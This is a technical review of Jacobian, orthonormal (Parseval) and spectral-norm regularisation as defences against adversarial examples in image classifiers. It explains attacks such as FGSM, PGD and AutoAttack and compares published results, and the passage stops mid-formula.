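# Jacobian, orthonormal and spectral-norm regularisation as defences against adversarial examples

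## Adversarial examples, first-order attacks and what these methods control

Jacobian regularisation, orthonormal regularisation and spectral normalisation are methods of training a neural network so that a small change to its input produces only a small change in its output. Researchers have tried all three as defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. An attacker limited to small changes can succeed only if those changes have a large effect on the network's output, so training should limit that effect.

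*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that small additive changes to an image can produce large changes at a network's last layer. It also gave a bound on how much each layer of an image classifier can amplify a change and proposed penalising these bounds during training, although the intended benefit was better accuracy on new data. Most of the later work concerns whether such a penalty stops a capable attacker.

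### The attacker's budget and the network's margin

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For a natural input x and a chosen measure of distance, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance ε of x and the network misclassifies it. ε is called the perturbation budget. Most studies also require that the network classifies x correctly.

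Researchers usually measure the change to an image with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε may change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker may concentrate on a few pixels or spread over all of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large enough to see easily.

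Carlini and colleagues concede that this setting is artificial, because real attackers need not respect an ℓp budget. They defend it by arguing that a network that fails in this setting will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They also assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network and all its weights.

A classifier outputs a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so the network misclassifies an input when its margin is negative. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so it can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it.

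### Jacobian, norms and Lipschitz constant

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value, taken at one input x. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns, one column for each colour value of each pixel. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)·δ

and the size of the Jacobian therefore determines how far the logits can move. There are two common ways to express that size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. (The singular values of a matrix are its stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions.) The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and with ten classes the Frobenius norm is at most √10, or about 3.2, times the spectral norm. A penalty on either one thus restrains the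 other to some degree.

The Jacobian describes one point. The Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space: it is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs,

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖

where "sup" means the smallest number that no pair exceeds. With Euclidean lengths, this constant equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere. A Jacobian measured at some test image therefore gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and no more than that.

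Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, that is, out of practical reach for large networks in general, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out in their survey of the field. An upper bound, on the other hand, is easy to derive. Suppose one function g follows another function f. Then

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ Lip(g)·‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ Lip(g)·Lip(f)·‖u − v‖

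so the constant of the chain is at most the product of the two constants. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias. The bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, and the most W can stretch that difference is its spectral norm ‖W‖₂. A convolution is also a linear operation, and the same rule applies to it. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values by zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For a plain network with n layers this gives

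Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖Wₙ‖₂

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes this product as the simplest upper bound. It follows that anyone who holds every layer's spectral norm at or below 1 also holds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network at or below 1. (Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, need separate treatment: such a block contributes 1 plus the constant of the part that the connection bypasses.)

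This bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. *Parseval Networks* (2017), which introduced orthonormal regularisation as a defence, notes that a network's constant can grow exponentially with depth; ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 each allow a factor of 1,024. The product equals the true constant only if each layer's most amplified output lies in the direction that the next layer amplifies most, which need not happen. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out more generally that multiplying the smallest valid constants for two layers need not give the smallest valid constant for the two combined.

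Luo and colleagues cite a calculation for very wide layers whose directions are independent and random. In that case, the product of the layers' spectral norms overstates the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of about π for every layer after the first, or roughly 30,000 for ten layers. They add that the directions in real networks are not independent. The figure therefore illustrates how loose the bound can become, but it doesn't estimate the gap for any particular network.

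### From a linear approximation to FGSM

Attackers use the same derivatives. A first-order attack is one that relies only on gradients of the network, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from a linear approximation of the training loss. For classifiers that loss is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a vector with one entry per input value. For a small change δ,

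loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The best choice for each is the full ε with the sign of gᵢ, which contributes ε|gᵢ|. The attack is therefore

x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

and its gain, to first order, is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, in other words ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

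Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker's best move is a step of length ε along the gradient g, δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the gain is ε‖g‖₂. The norm that measures the gain is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

The pairing matters for the defences because most of them limit Euclidean quantities, while many attacks work under ℓ∞. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have size 0.01, its ℓ2 norm is 0.55 and its ℓ1 norm is 30.7. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 then raises the loss by about 0.28, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 raises it by about 0.96. The ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ2 norm, where d is the number of input values. This factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

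Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples mainly to this growth with dimension, since many tiny changes add up even in a purely linear model. Random noise does not add up in the same way, because its expected product with any fixed gradient is zero. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, their FGSM attack caused a simple softmax classifier to misclassify 99.9 per cent of the images and a maxout network (a deeper network with a different activation function) to misclassify 89.4 per cent.

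The linear account is less secure as an explanation. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into many regions and apply a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the path in the FGSM direction crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. A gradient computed at the original image can therefore become inaccurate well before the perturbation reaches its allowed size, which is a good reason to recompute it during the attack.

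### PGD and the stronger attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Against an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
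4. Project the result back into the allowed region: cut any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keep all values in the valid range for an image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations and, for a stronger attack, restart from other random points.

For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the normalised gradient and shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it grows beyond that.

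Measured robustness depends a good deal on the attack and its settings. Mądry and colleagues attacked their own defended CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its accuracy fell from 87.3 per cent on unchanged images to 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8 per cent under PGD with 20 steps. An evaluation using only FGSM would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points, even though the defence was sound. Mądry and colleagues also cite a more misleading FGSM-only evaluation, in which an earlier study reported 70 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey.

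Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand every first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss. The conjecture has not held up as a rule for evaluation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. High accuracy under PGD is therefore evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attack worked properly on that network.

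Three other attacks appear often in the studies of these defences.

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, without a fixed perturbation budget. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, computes the nearest decision boundary of that approximation exactly, moves there, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the true minimum, but on CIFAR-10 its changes were about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

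The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), also searches for a small perturbation. It minimises the perturbation's squared ℓ2 length plus a constant c times a term that stays positive until the attacker's chosen class has the highest logit. A change of variables keeps all pixels in the valid range. The attacker has to find a suitable c; the implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, uses binary search.

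AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. On 49 defended networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points.

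### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Adversarial training is the defence researchers compare all others to. At each training step, the defender attacks the current network and trains it on the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a two-layer problem in which the defender chooses the weights that minimise the average of the highest loss an attacker can reach within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum.

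The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends on the attack used to generate the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM, and the error of their MNIST network on FGSM images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86 per cent or more. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM images overfit to that narrow set of images and show no robustness against PGD. Training with PGD takes longer because every training step contains several extra gradient computations. A good part of the interest in regularisation comes from the hope that a penalty could achieve the same effect with less computation.

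A defence can also appear to work because of gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer point to adversarial examples that still exist. Gradient attacks then fail, and the measured robust accuracy goes up. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain that this can happen, by design or by accident, when gradients are missing, too small or too noisy. They attacked several published defences with a method that uses only the network's outputs to estimate a useful direction for the attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the accuracy of a defence that denoises images before classifying them fell from 75 per cent to zero. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its original 47 per cent.

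All three regularisation methods aim to make derivatives smaller, so a low success rate for a gradient attack can be misleading. The decision boundary may have moved away from the data, or the gradients may merely no longer guide the attack effectively. Researchers can distinguish these cases with checks such as attacks that do not use gradients.

### What each regulariser acts on

Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, usually its squared Frobenius norm, to the training loss. It directly penalises the network's sensitivity to its input, but only at the training inputs. The related input-gradient penalty replaces the Jacobian with a single vector, the gradient of the loss. Orthonormal regularisation acts on the weights without using the data. It pushes the rows or columns of each weight matrix towards length 1 and right angles to each other, so that all the layer's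 singular values stay near 1, including the small ones. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. It targets only that value, but scales the others by the same factor. According to Luo and colleagues, methods that act on weights are simple and scale well but typically control only the loose layerwise bound, whereas penalties on gradients act more directly on sensitivity but are often local and take more computation.

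### A worked example with two matrices

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows what these quantities do and do not reveal. It has two inputs, two classes and no activation function:

f(x) = W₂·W₁·x, with W₁ = diag(3, 0.5), W₂ = diag(0.5, 2) and x = (1, 0.5)

Here diag(a, b) is the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. The two matrices have spectral norms 3 and 2, so the layerwise bound is 6. Their product, which is the Jacobian at every input, is diag(1.5, 1), and its spectral norm is 1.5. The bound is four times the actual norm because W₁ stretches the first coordinate most and W₂ stretches the second most.

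The logits at x are 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 1 if the first class is correct. The gradient of the margin is the first row of the Jacobian minus the second, (1.5, −1), and its ℓ2 norm is √3.25 ≈ 1.803. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the exact ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary as the margin divided by this norm. Here the distance is 1/1.803 ≈ 0.555. For an ℓ∞ attack, the divisor is the gradient's ℓ1 norm, so the attacker needs a budget of 1/2.5 = 0.4.

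Now divide each matrix by its spectral norm, as spectral normalisation does.

| Quantity | Original network | After division |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | diag(3, 0.5) | diag(1, 0.167) |
| W₂ | diag(0.5, 2) | diag(0.25, 1) |
| Layerwise bound | 6 | 1 |
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Margin at x | 1 | 0.167 |
| Length of the margin's gradient | 1.803 | 0.300 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.555 | 0.555 |

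Every measure of sensitivity is now six times smaller, but so is the margin. The decision boundary has not moved, so the attacker needs the same change as before. This also holds for a deep ReLU network without biases, because dividing its weight matrices by positive numbers only scales all logits by a common factor. If the network has biases, the boundary can move, because the division changes how large they are relative to the other terms.

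The methods may still work, because they operate during training, whereas the example divides the matrices afterwards. A network without constraints can lower its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its weights, which increases the margin but does not improve robustness. Once a penalty or a cap restricts the scale, training has to lower the loss in another way, for instance by changing the directions to which the network responds. Such a change can move the boundary away from the data or closer to it. If both matrices in the example become the identity, which is perfectly orthonormal, the spectral norm of the Jacobian falls from 1.5 to 1. However, the boundary moves closer, to a distance of 0.354, because the margin falls to 0.5 while the length of its gradient falls only to 1.414.

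The gradient is no better guide to robustness when the logits are scaled up. If the original network's logits are multiplied by 100, the boundary is still 0.555 away, but the wrong class now has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is practically zero. Croce and Hein found this effect in a real CIFAR-10 network. Their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.7 per cent, hardly below the 81.3 per cent on unchanged images, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2 per cent. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

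How far an attacker must move an input depends on the ratio of the margin to the size of its gradient, measured in the norm dual to the one used for the perturbation. In a deep network this ratio is only a local estimate, because the gradient changes between the input and the decision boundary. A small gradient alone therefore does not prove that a network is robust. Showing that a regulariser has made a network more robust requires either an attack strong enough to find any adversarial examples that exist, or a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the prediction.

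## Parseval networks: keeping weight matrices close to orthonormal

*Parseval Networks* is the natural starting point because it turned the 2013 proposal to restrain each layer into a working algorithm, and because other groups later tested that algorithm with iterated attacks. The paper itself offered no robustness certificate, and its five authors, then at Facebook AI Research, measured robustness only with FGSM, a relatively weak attack.

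### The bound on adversarial loss

The method rests on two Lipschitz constants. Λ is the constant of the network, from input to logits, and λ is the constant of the loss as a function of the logits. If an attacker moves the input by at most ε, the logits move by at most Λε and the loss rises by at most λΛε. Averaging over all inputs gives

adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + λ · Λ · ε

where "adversarial loss" means the average of the highest loss an attacker can reach within the budget. For the cross-entropy, λ is at most √2 if Λ and ε refer to Euclidean length, and at most 2 if they refer to the ℓ∞ norm.

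With Λ = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, no attacker can add more than 0.71 to the average loss. With Λ = 100, the bound permits an increase of 71, which is too loose to be useful, since a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. A small second term therefore limits what any attacker can do, but a large one does not prove that the network is vulnerable. The first term, the clean loss, rises when Λ becomes very small, because a network whose logits barely change with the input cannot produce large margins.

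### The penalty and its effect on one singular value

*Parseval Networks* aims to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1. The hidden layers together then have a constant of at most 1, and only the last layer sets the scale of the logits. That layer gets ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.

The team considered it impractical to compute the largest singular value of every matrix during training. They chose orthonormal rows instead, which fix all singular values at 1. Limiting the length of the rows would not be enough, because a matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 10. A matrix with orthonormal rows is called a "Parseval tight frame", which gives the method its name.

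For a weight matrix W with no more rows than columns, the penalty is

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖W·Wᵀ − I‖²

Each entry of W·Wᵀ is the inner product of two rows. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the rows are orthonormal. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm takes a single gradient step on this penalty:

W ← (1 + β)·W − β·W·Wᵀ·W

(Strictly, the derivative has another factor of 2, which β can absorb.) One step does not make W exactly orthonormal. Repeating it to convergence after every training step would, but this would take much more computation and might move the weights far from where the training step had put them. For large fully connected layers, the team saved more time by updating only a random 30 per cent of the rows.

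The singular value decomposition W = U·Σ·Vᵀ shows what the step does. Since W·Wᵀ·W = U·Σ³·Vᵀ, the singular directions stay as they are and each singular value changes on its own:

σ ← (1 + β)·σ − β·σ³

In the CIFAR experiments, β was 0.0003, so a singular value of 1.5 becomes 1.50045 − 0.00101, or about 1.4994, and a value of 0.5 rises to about 0.5001. A value of 1 does not change.

Each of these updates moves the singular values only slightly towards 1. On their own, about 1,900 updates would be needed to bring a singular value of 1.5 down to 1.1. With batches of 128 images, that is about five passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, and the experiments used 200. Although the ordinary training steps can push the other way, the singular values of a fully connected network trained with these updates on CIFAR-10 lay close to 1. Ordinary training alone produced a wide spread, and ordinary training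 with weight decay left many singular values near zero.

Raising small singular values does not reduce sensitivity, but it preserves information. The team counted how many dimensions they needed to capture 99 per cent of the variance in a layer's activations. In the third layer of the fully connected network, this was 81.9 per cent of all dimensions with Parseval training, 0.5 per cent with weight decay, and 0.4 per cent with weight decay and adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was still more robust than the one trained with weight decay alone, so robustness evidently does not require activations that vary across many dimensions.

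### Convolutions and residual layers

A convolution applies the same small kernel at every position of its input. The method arranges the kernel as a matrix W with one row per output channel, and each row multiplies the patch of values under the kernel. Because neighbouring patches overlap, a one-dimensional kernel of width 2k + 1 uses each input value in up to 2k + 1 patches, so the Euclidean norm of all the patches together can be up to √(2k + 1) times that of the input. The convolution's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √(2k + 1)·‖W‖₂. The method divides the layer's output by √(2k + 1), which lowers this bound to 1 when ‖W‖₂ = 1. For a 3-by-3 kernel on an image, each value appears in up to nine patches, so the divisor is 3.

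The divisor is a worst-case figure. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) showed in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the spectral norm of a convolution lies between ‖W‖₂ and √n·‖W‖₂, where n is the number of repetitions. After the division, a 3-by-3 convolution with orthonormal W can therefore have any spectral norm from 1/3 to 1. A stack of layers with norms near 1/3 would shrink the signal severely unless another part of the network restored its scale.

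Residual layers need a different correction, because a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and its skip connection can together have a constant of 2. The networks in the CIFAR experiments contain 12 such blocks, so the constant could grow by a factor of up to 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum of the two outputs, a + b, with a convex combination, α·a + (1 − α)·b with α between 0 and 1, whose constant cannot exceed the larger of the two constants. The network learns the coefficients during training, and after each step the algorithm moves them to the nearest pair of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For example, (0.7, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.4).

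### The results of 2017

The team trained wide residual networks on three sets of small colour images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). The comparison networks had the same architecture and used weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. For adversarial training, the team replaced half of every batch with images generated by a one-step attack.

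The attack was FGSM under the ℓ∞ norm. The team justified this choice by the fact that FGSM examples transfer from one network to another, so that they represent an attacker who does not know the network. They stated the size of a perturbation δ as a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

so a lower value means a larger perturbation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | SNR 40 | SNR 33 | CIFAR-100, clean | SNR 40 | SNR 33 |
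|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Orthonormality only | 95.82 | 78.79 | 61.38 | 81.07 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| Full Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| Ordinary + adversarial | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| Orthonormality only + adversarial | 95.59 | 87.02 | 85.23 | 80.34 | 53.21 | 52.60 |
| Full Parseval + adversarial | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 | 80.19 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

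The paper emphasises the result on CIFAR-100 at an SNR of 40, where the full method reached 55.41 per cent accuracy, compared with 44.62 per cent for ordinary training. Accuracy on unchanged images also rose on both CIFAR sets, which is unusual for a defence. The effects on SVHN were small. At an SNR of 40, accuracy rose from 92.71 to 93.55 per cent, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 98.38 to 98.13 per cent.

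Orthonormality accounts for only part of the gain. On CIFAR-100 at an SNR of 40, it contributed about half, and the convex combinations contributed the rest. At an SNR of 33, orthonormality alone lowered accuracy from 67.21 to 61.38 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 34.49 to 32.99 per cent on CIFAR-100.

Combining Parseval training with adversarial training also gives erratic results. The paper recommends the combination for large perturbations, but on CIFAR-100 at an SNR of 33 it scored 39.56 per cent, below both the 51.78 per cent for adversarial training alone and the score for the Parseval network without adversarial training. The paper does not report variation across repeated runs, so chance may explain some of these irregularities.

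Another limitation is that the constraint limits Euclidean sensitivity, whereas the attack had an ℓ∞ budget. For images of this size, a perturbation's Euclidean norm can be up to 55 times its ℓ∞ norm. *Parseval Networks* mentions a remedy, limiting the sum of absolute values in each row, but the experiments did not include it.

### What an SNR of 40 means in pixels

An SNR of 40 means that the perturbation has one hundredth of the Euclidean length of the image. To convert this into an ℓ∞ budget, assume that FGSM changes each of the d input values by the full ε. Then ‖δ‖₂ = ε·√d. The length of the image is r·√d, where r is the root mean square of its values. The factor √d cancels, which leaves

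ε = r · 10^(−SNR/20)

The result depends on whether x is the image before or after normalisation, which subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The team normalised the CIFAR images, so the first assumption is that x is the normalised image, which makes r about 1 and ε 0.01 standard deviations. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) gives the channel standard deviations of CIFAR-10 as about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the budget is about 0.0025, or 0.6/255. If x is the original image instead, r is about 0.54 and the budget is 1.4/255.

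At an SNR of 33, the same calculation gives 1.4/255 or 3.1/255. On either assumption, the largest perturbations in the table are well below the budget of 8/255 that later became common for CIFAR-10. They also come from a single gradient step, which can greatly overstate the robustness of an undefended network, so the ordinary network's 67.21 per cent is an uncertain baseline.

### Tests with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack

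*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still lists Parseval networks among the defences that modify the model, but tests with iterated attacks give less reason for confidence in them.

*Deep Defense* (2018) used FGSM and DeepFool to compare its own regulariser with Parseval training on four networks. The DeepFool column below shows the average norm of the perturbation DeepFool needed, relative to the norm of the image, so higher is better. The FGSM columns show accuracy in per cent. The full budget is the perturbation size at which half of the images fool the network trained with *Deep Defense*'s regulariser.

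| Network | DeepFool: before → after Parseval | FGSM, half budget | FGSM, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.111 → 0.111 | 29.08 → 28.95 | 3.31 → 2.96 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.205 → 0.203 | 53.88 → 66.48 | 19.75 → 19.64 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.0259 → 0.0342 | 37.84 → 50.43 | 23.85 → 22.13 |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 0.0420 → 0.0433 | 49.22 → 49.75 | 33.56 → 17.74 |

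Only the small convolutional network became clearly harder to fool with DeepFool. LeNet's FGSM accuracy rose by more than 12 percentage points at half the budget, but the distance that DeepFool found did not increase. At the full budget, Parseval training lowered FGSM accuracy on all four networks, as orthonormality alone had done in the original experiments at an SNR of 33.

The comparison puts the method at some disadvantage. The experimenters fine-tuned existing networks instead of training new ones, with β at 0.0001 for MNIST and 0.0003 for CIFAR-10. At 0.0001, a small deviation of a singular value from 1 takes about 3,500 updates to halve. The MNIST runs lasted only a few epochs, so the weights may have moved very little towards orthonormality.

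Tsuzuku and colleagues ran a closer replication. Following the original study, they trained a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN and attacked it with 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, without random restarts. Each row gives the accuracy in per cent for one ℓ2 perturbation size.

| Perturbation size | Parseval | Weight decay | Spectral norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
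| None | 98.30 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 96.38 |
| 0.2 | 71.35 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 86.90 |
| 0.5 | 17.92 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 55.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.94 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 17.69 |

The Parseval network did slightly worse than ordinary weight decay at every perturbation size. The differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them, but they show no gain. The smallest perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of 0.2, is also modest. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, it changes each by about 0.9/255. If SVHN images resemble CIFAR-10 images in brightness and contrast, this is close to an SNR of 40, at which the original Parseval network had 93.55 per cent accuracy under FGSM.

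### Why the constraint may not bind

Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the failure to batch normalisation. At test time, this layer multiplies each channel i by

γᵢ / √(vᵢ + c)

where γᵢ is a learned factor, vᵢ the variance of the channel during training and c a small constant. Suppose that a regulariser halves all the values that a convolution produces. The standard deviation √vᵢ halves as well, the multiplier doubles, and the next layer receives almost the same values as before. The same happens to the division by √(2k + 1) wherever batch normalisation follows the convolution. Orthonormal weights then still influence the relative sizes of the singular values, but they no longer limit the Lipschitz constant of the layer.

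Lipschitz-margin training, the most robust method in the table, includes batch normalisation when it estimates the network's Lipschitz constant. During training, it also raises the logits of the wrong classes in proportion to that estimate, which forces the network to learn larger margins. Because Parseval training does neither, the better results of Lipschitz-margin training do not show how much of the problem batch normalisation caused.

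Further evidence comes from training. In *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) considered a network that gives the correct class a score of 1 and all others 0. Its outputs for two images of different classes are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. If the images themselves are 0.25 apart in that norm, the network needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 4. They found enough close pairs in common datasets to conclude that a small constant would prevent the training error from reaching zero. Under Parseval training the loss still falls to zero, which they attribute to the method ignoring batch normalisation and using a very small β.

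They also tested robustness to 15 kinds of ordinary image corruption on CIFAR-10. Parseval training reduced the average error on corrupted images from 31.6 to 30.5 per cent. It reduced the error on clean images more, from 11.9 to 10.2 per cent, so the additional error due to corruption grew slightly. A PGD-trained network had an error of 18.8 per cent on the corrupted images, but that network was larger and its training differed in other ways.

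Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, found that a larger β, 0.01, worked best for their 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and they updated all rows of each matrix. At this value, a small deviation of a singular value from 1 halves in about 35 updates. They confirmed the improvement on clean images. Under both FGSM and DeepFool, the most robust networks combined Parseval training with their own regulariser, which limits how quickly the distances between classes change from layer to layer. This result is more favourable than that of Tsuzuku and colleagues, but these networks also contained batch normalisation, and DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

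*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) pursues the same goal without requiring orthonormality. It allows any weights that do not increase Euclidean distances, which gives training more freedom. Its authors could not obtain any Parseval networks for a direct comparison.

### A comparison under 100-step PGD

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, tested Parseval networks against a much stronger attack. They compared the networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its weighted similarity to training examples. For some kernels, the Lipschitz constant can be approximated efficiently and limited during training.

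The Parseval networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and β = 0.5. At this value, a singular value of 1.1 falls to 0.985 in one step and rises to 0.9996 in the next, so the weights are close to orthonormal. One version used ReLU and the other MaxMin, an activation function that sorts its inputs in pairs and so passes on all of them. The attack was 100-step PGD from a random start, with either the cross-entropy or the Carlini–Wagner loss. The ℓ2 budgets ran from 1 to 6 and the ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1 to 0.6.

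The kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel was more accurate than both Parseval networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and more robust to both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A second type of kernel machine only matched the ReLU version. MaxMin helped considerably against ℓ∞ attacks but little against ℓ2 attacks. The cross-entropy version of PGD found stronger attacks than the Carlini–Wagner version on the Parseval networks, but not on the kernel machines.

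These results rank the methods but do not show how much Parseval training gains over ordinary training, because the comparison included no undefended network. The constraint was also loose, allowing a total Lipschitz constant of 100 for the ℓ2 tests and 1,000 for the ℓ∞ tests. For CIFAR-10, a separate residual network first turned each image into 512 features, and PGD altered those features rather than the pixels, so the result provides little evidence about attacks on images.

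### Softer penalties and the 2025 work on compression

Later penalties define orthogonality differently. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) applies it to the whole convolution instead of the reshaped kernel, so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is close to 1. In a robustness test with a simple black-box attack on a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the penalty made adversarial examples much harder to find. Such an attack avoids the problem of masked gradients but searches less efficiently than PGD with full access to the network.

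*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) reports AutoAttack results for layers that are orthogonal by construction. A network with exactly orthogonal reshaped kernels had 74.47 per cent accuracy on clean images and 66.10 per cent under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The network was trained for provable robustness, so the result does not carry over to a soft penalty.

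Schotthöfer and colleagues use an orthogonality-type penalty for a different purpose. They compress networks by replacing each weight matrix with a product U·S·Vᵀ, in which U and V have orthonormal columns and S is a small square matrix. Compression of this kind can make a network more sensitive to attacks. Their penalty is

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²·I‖

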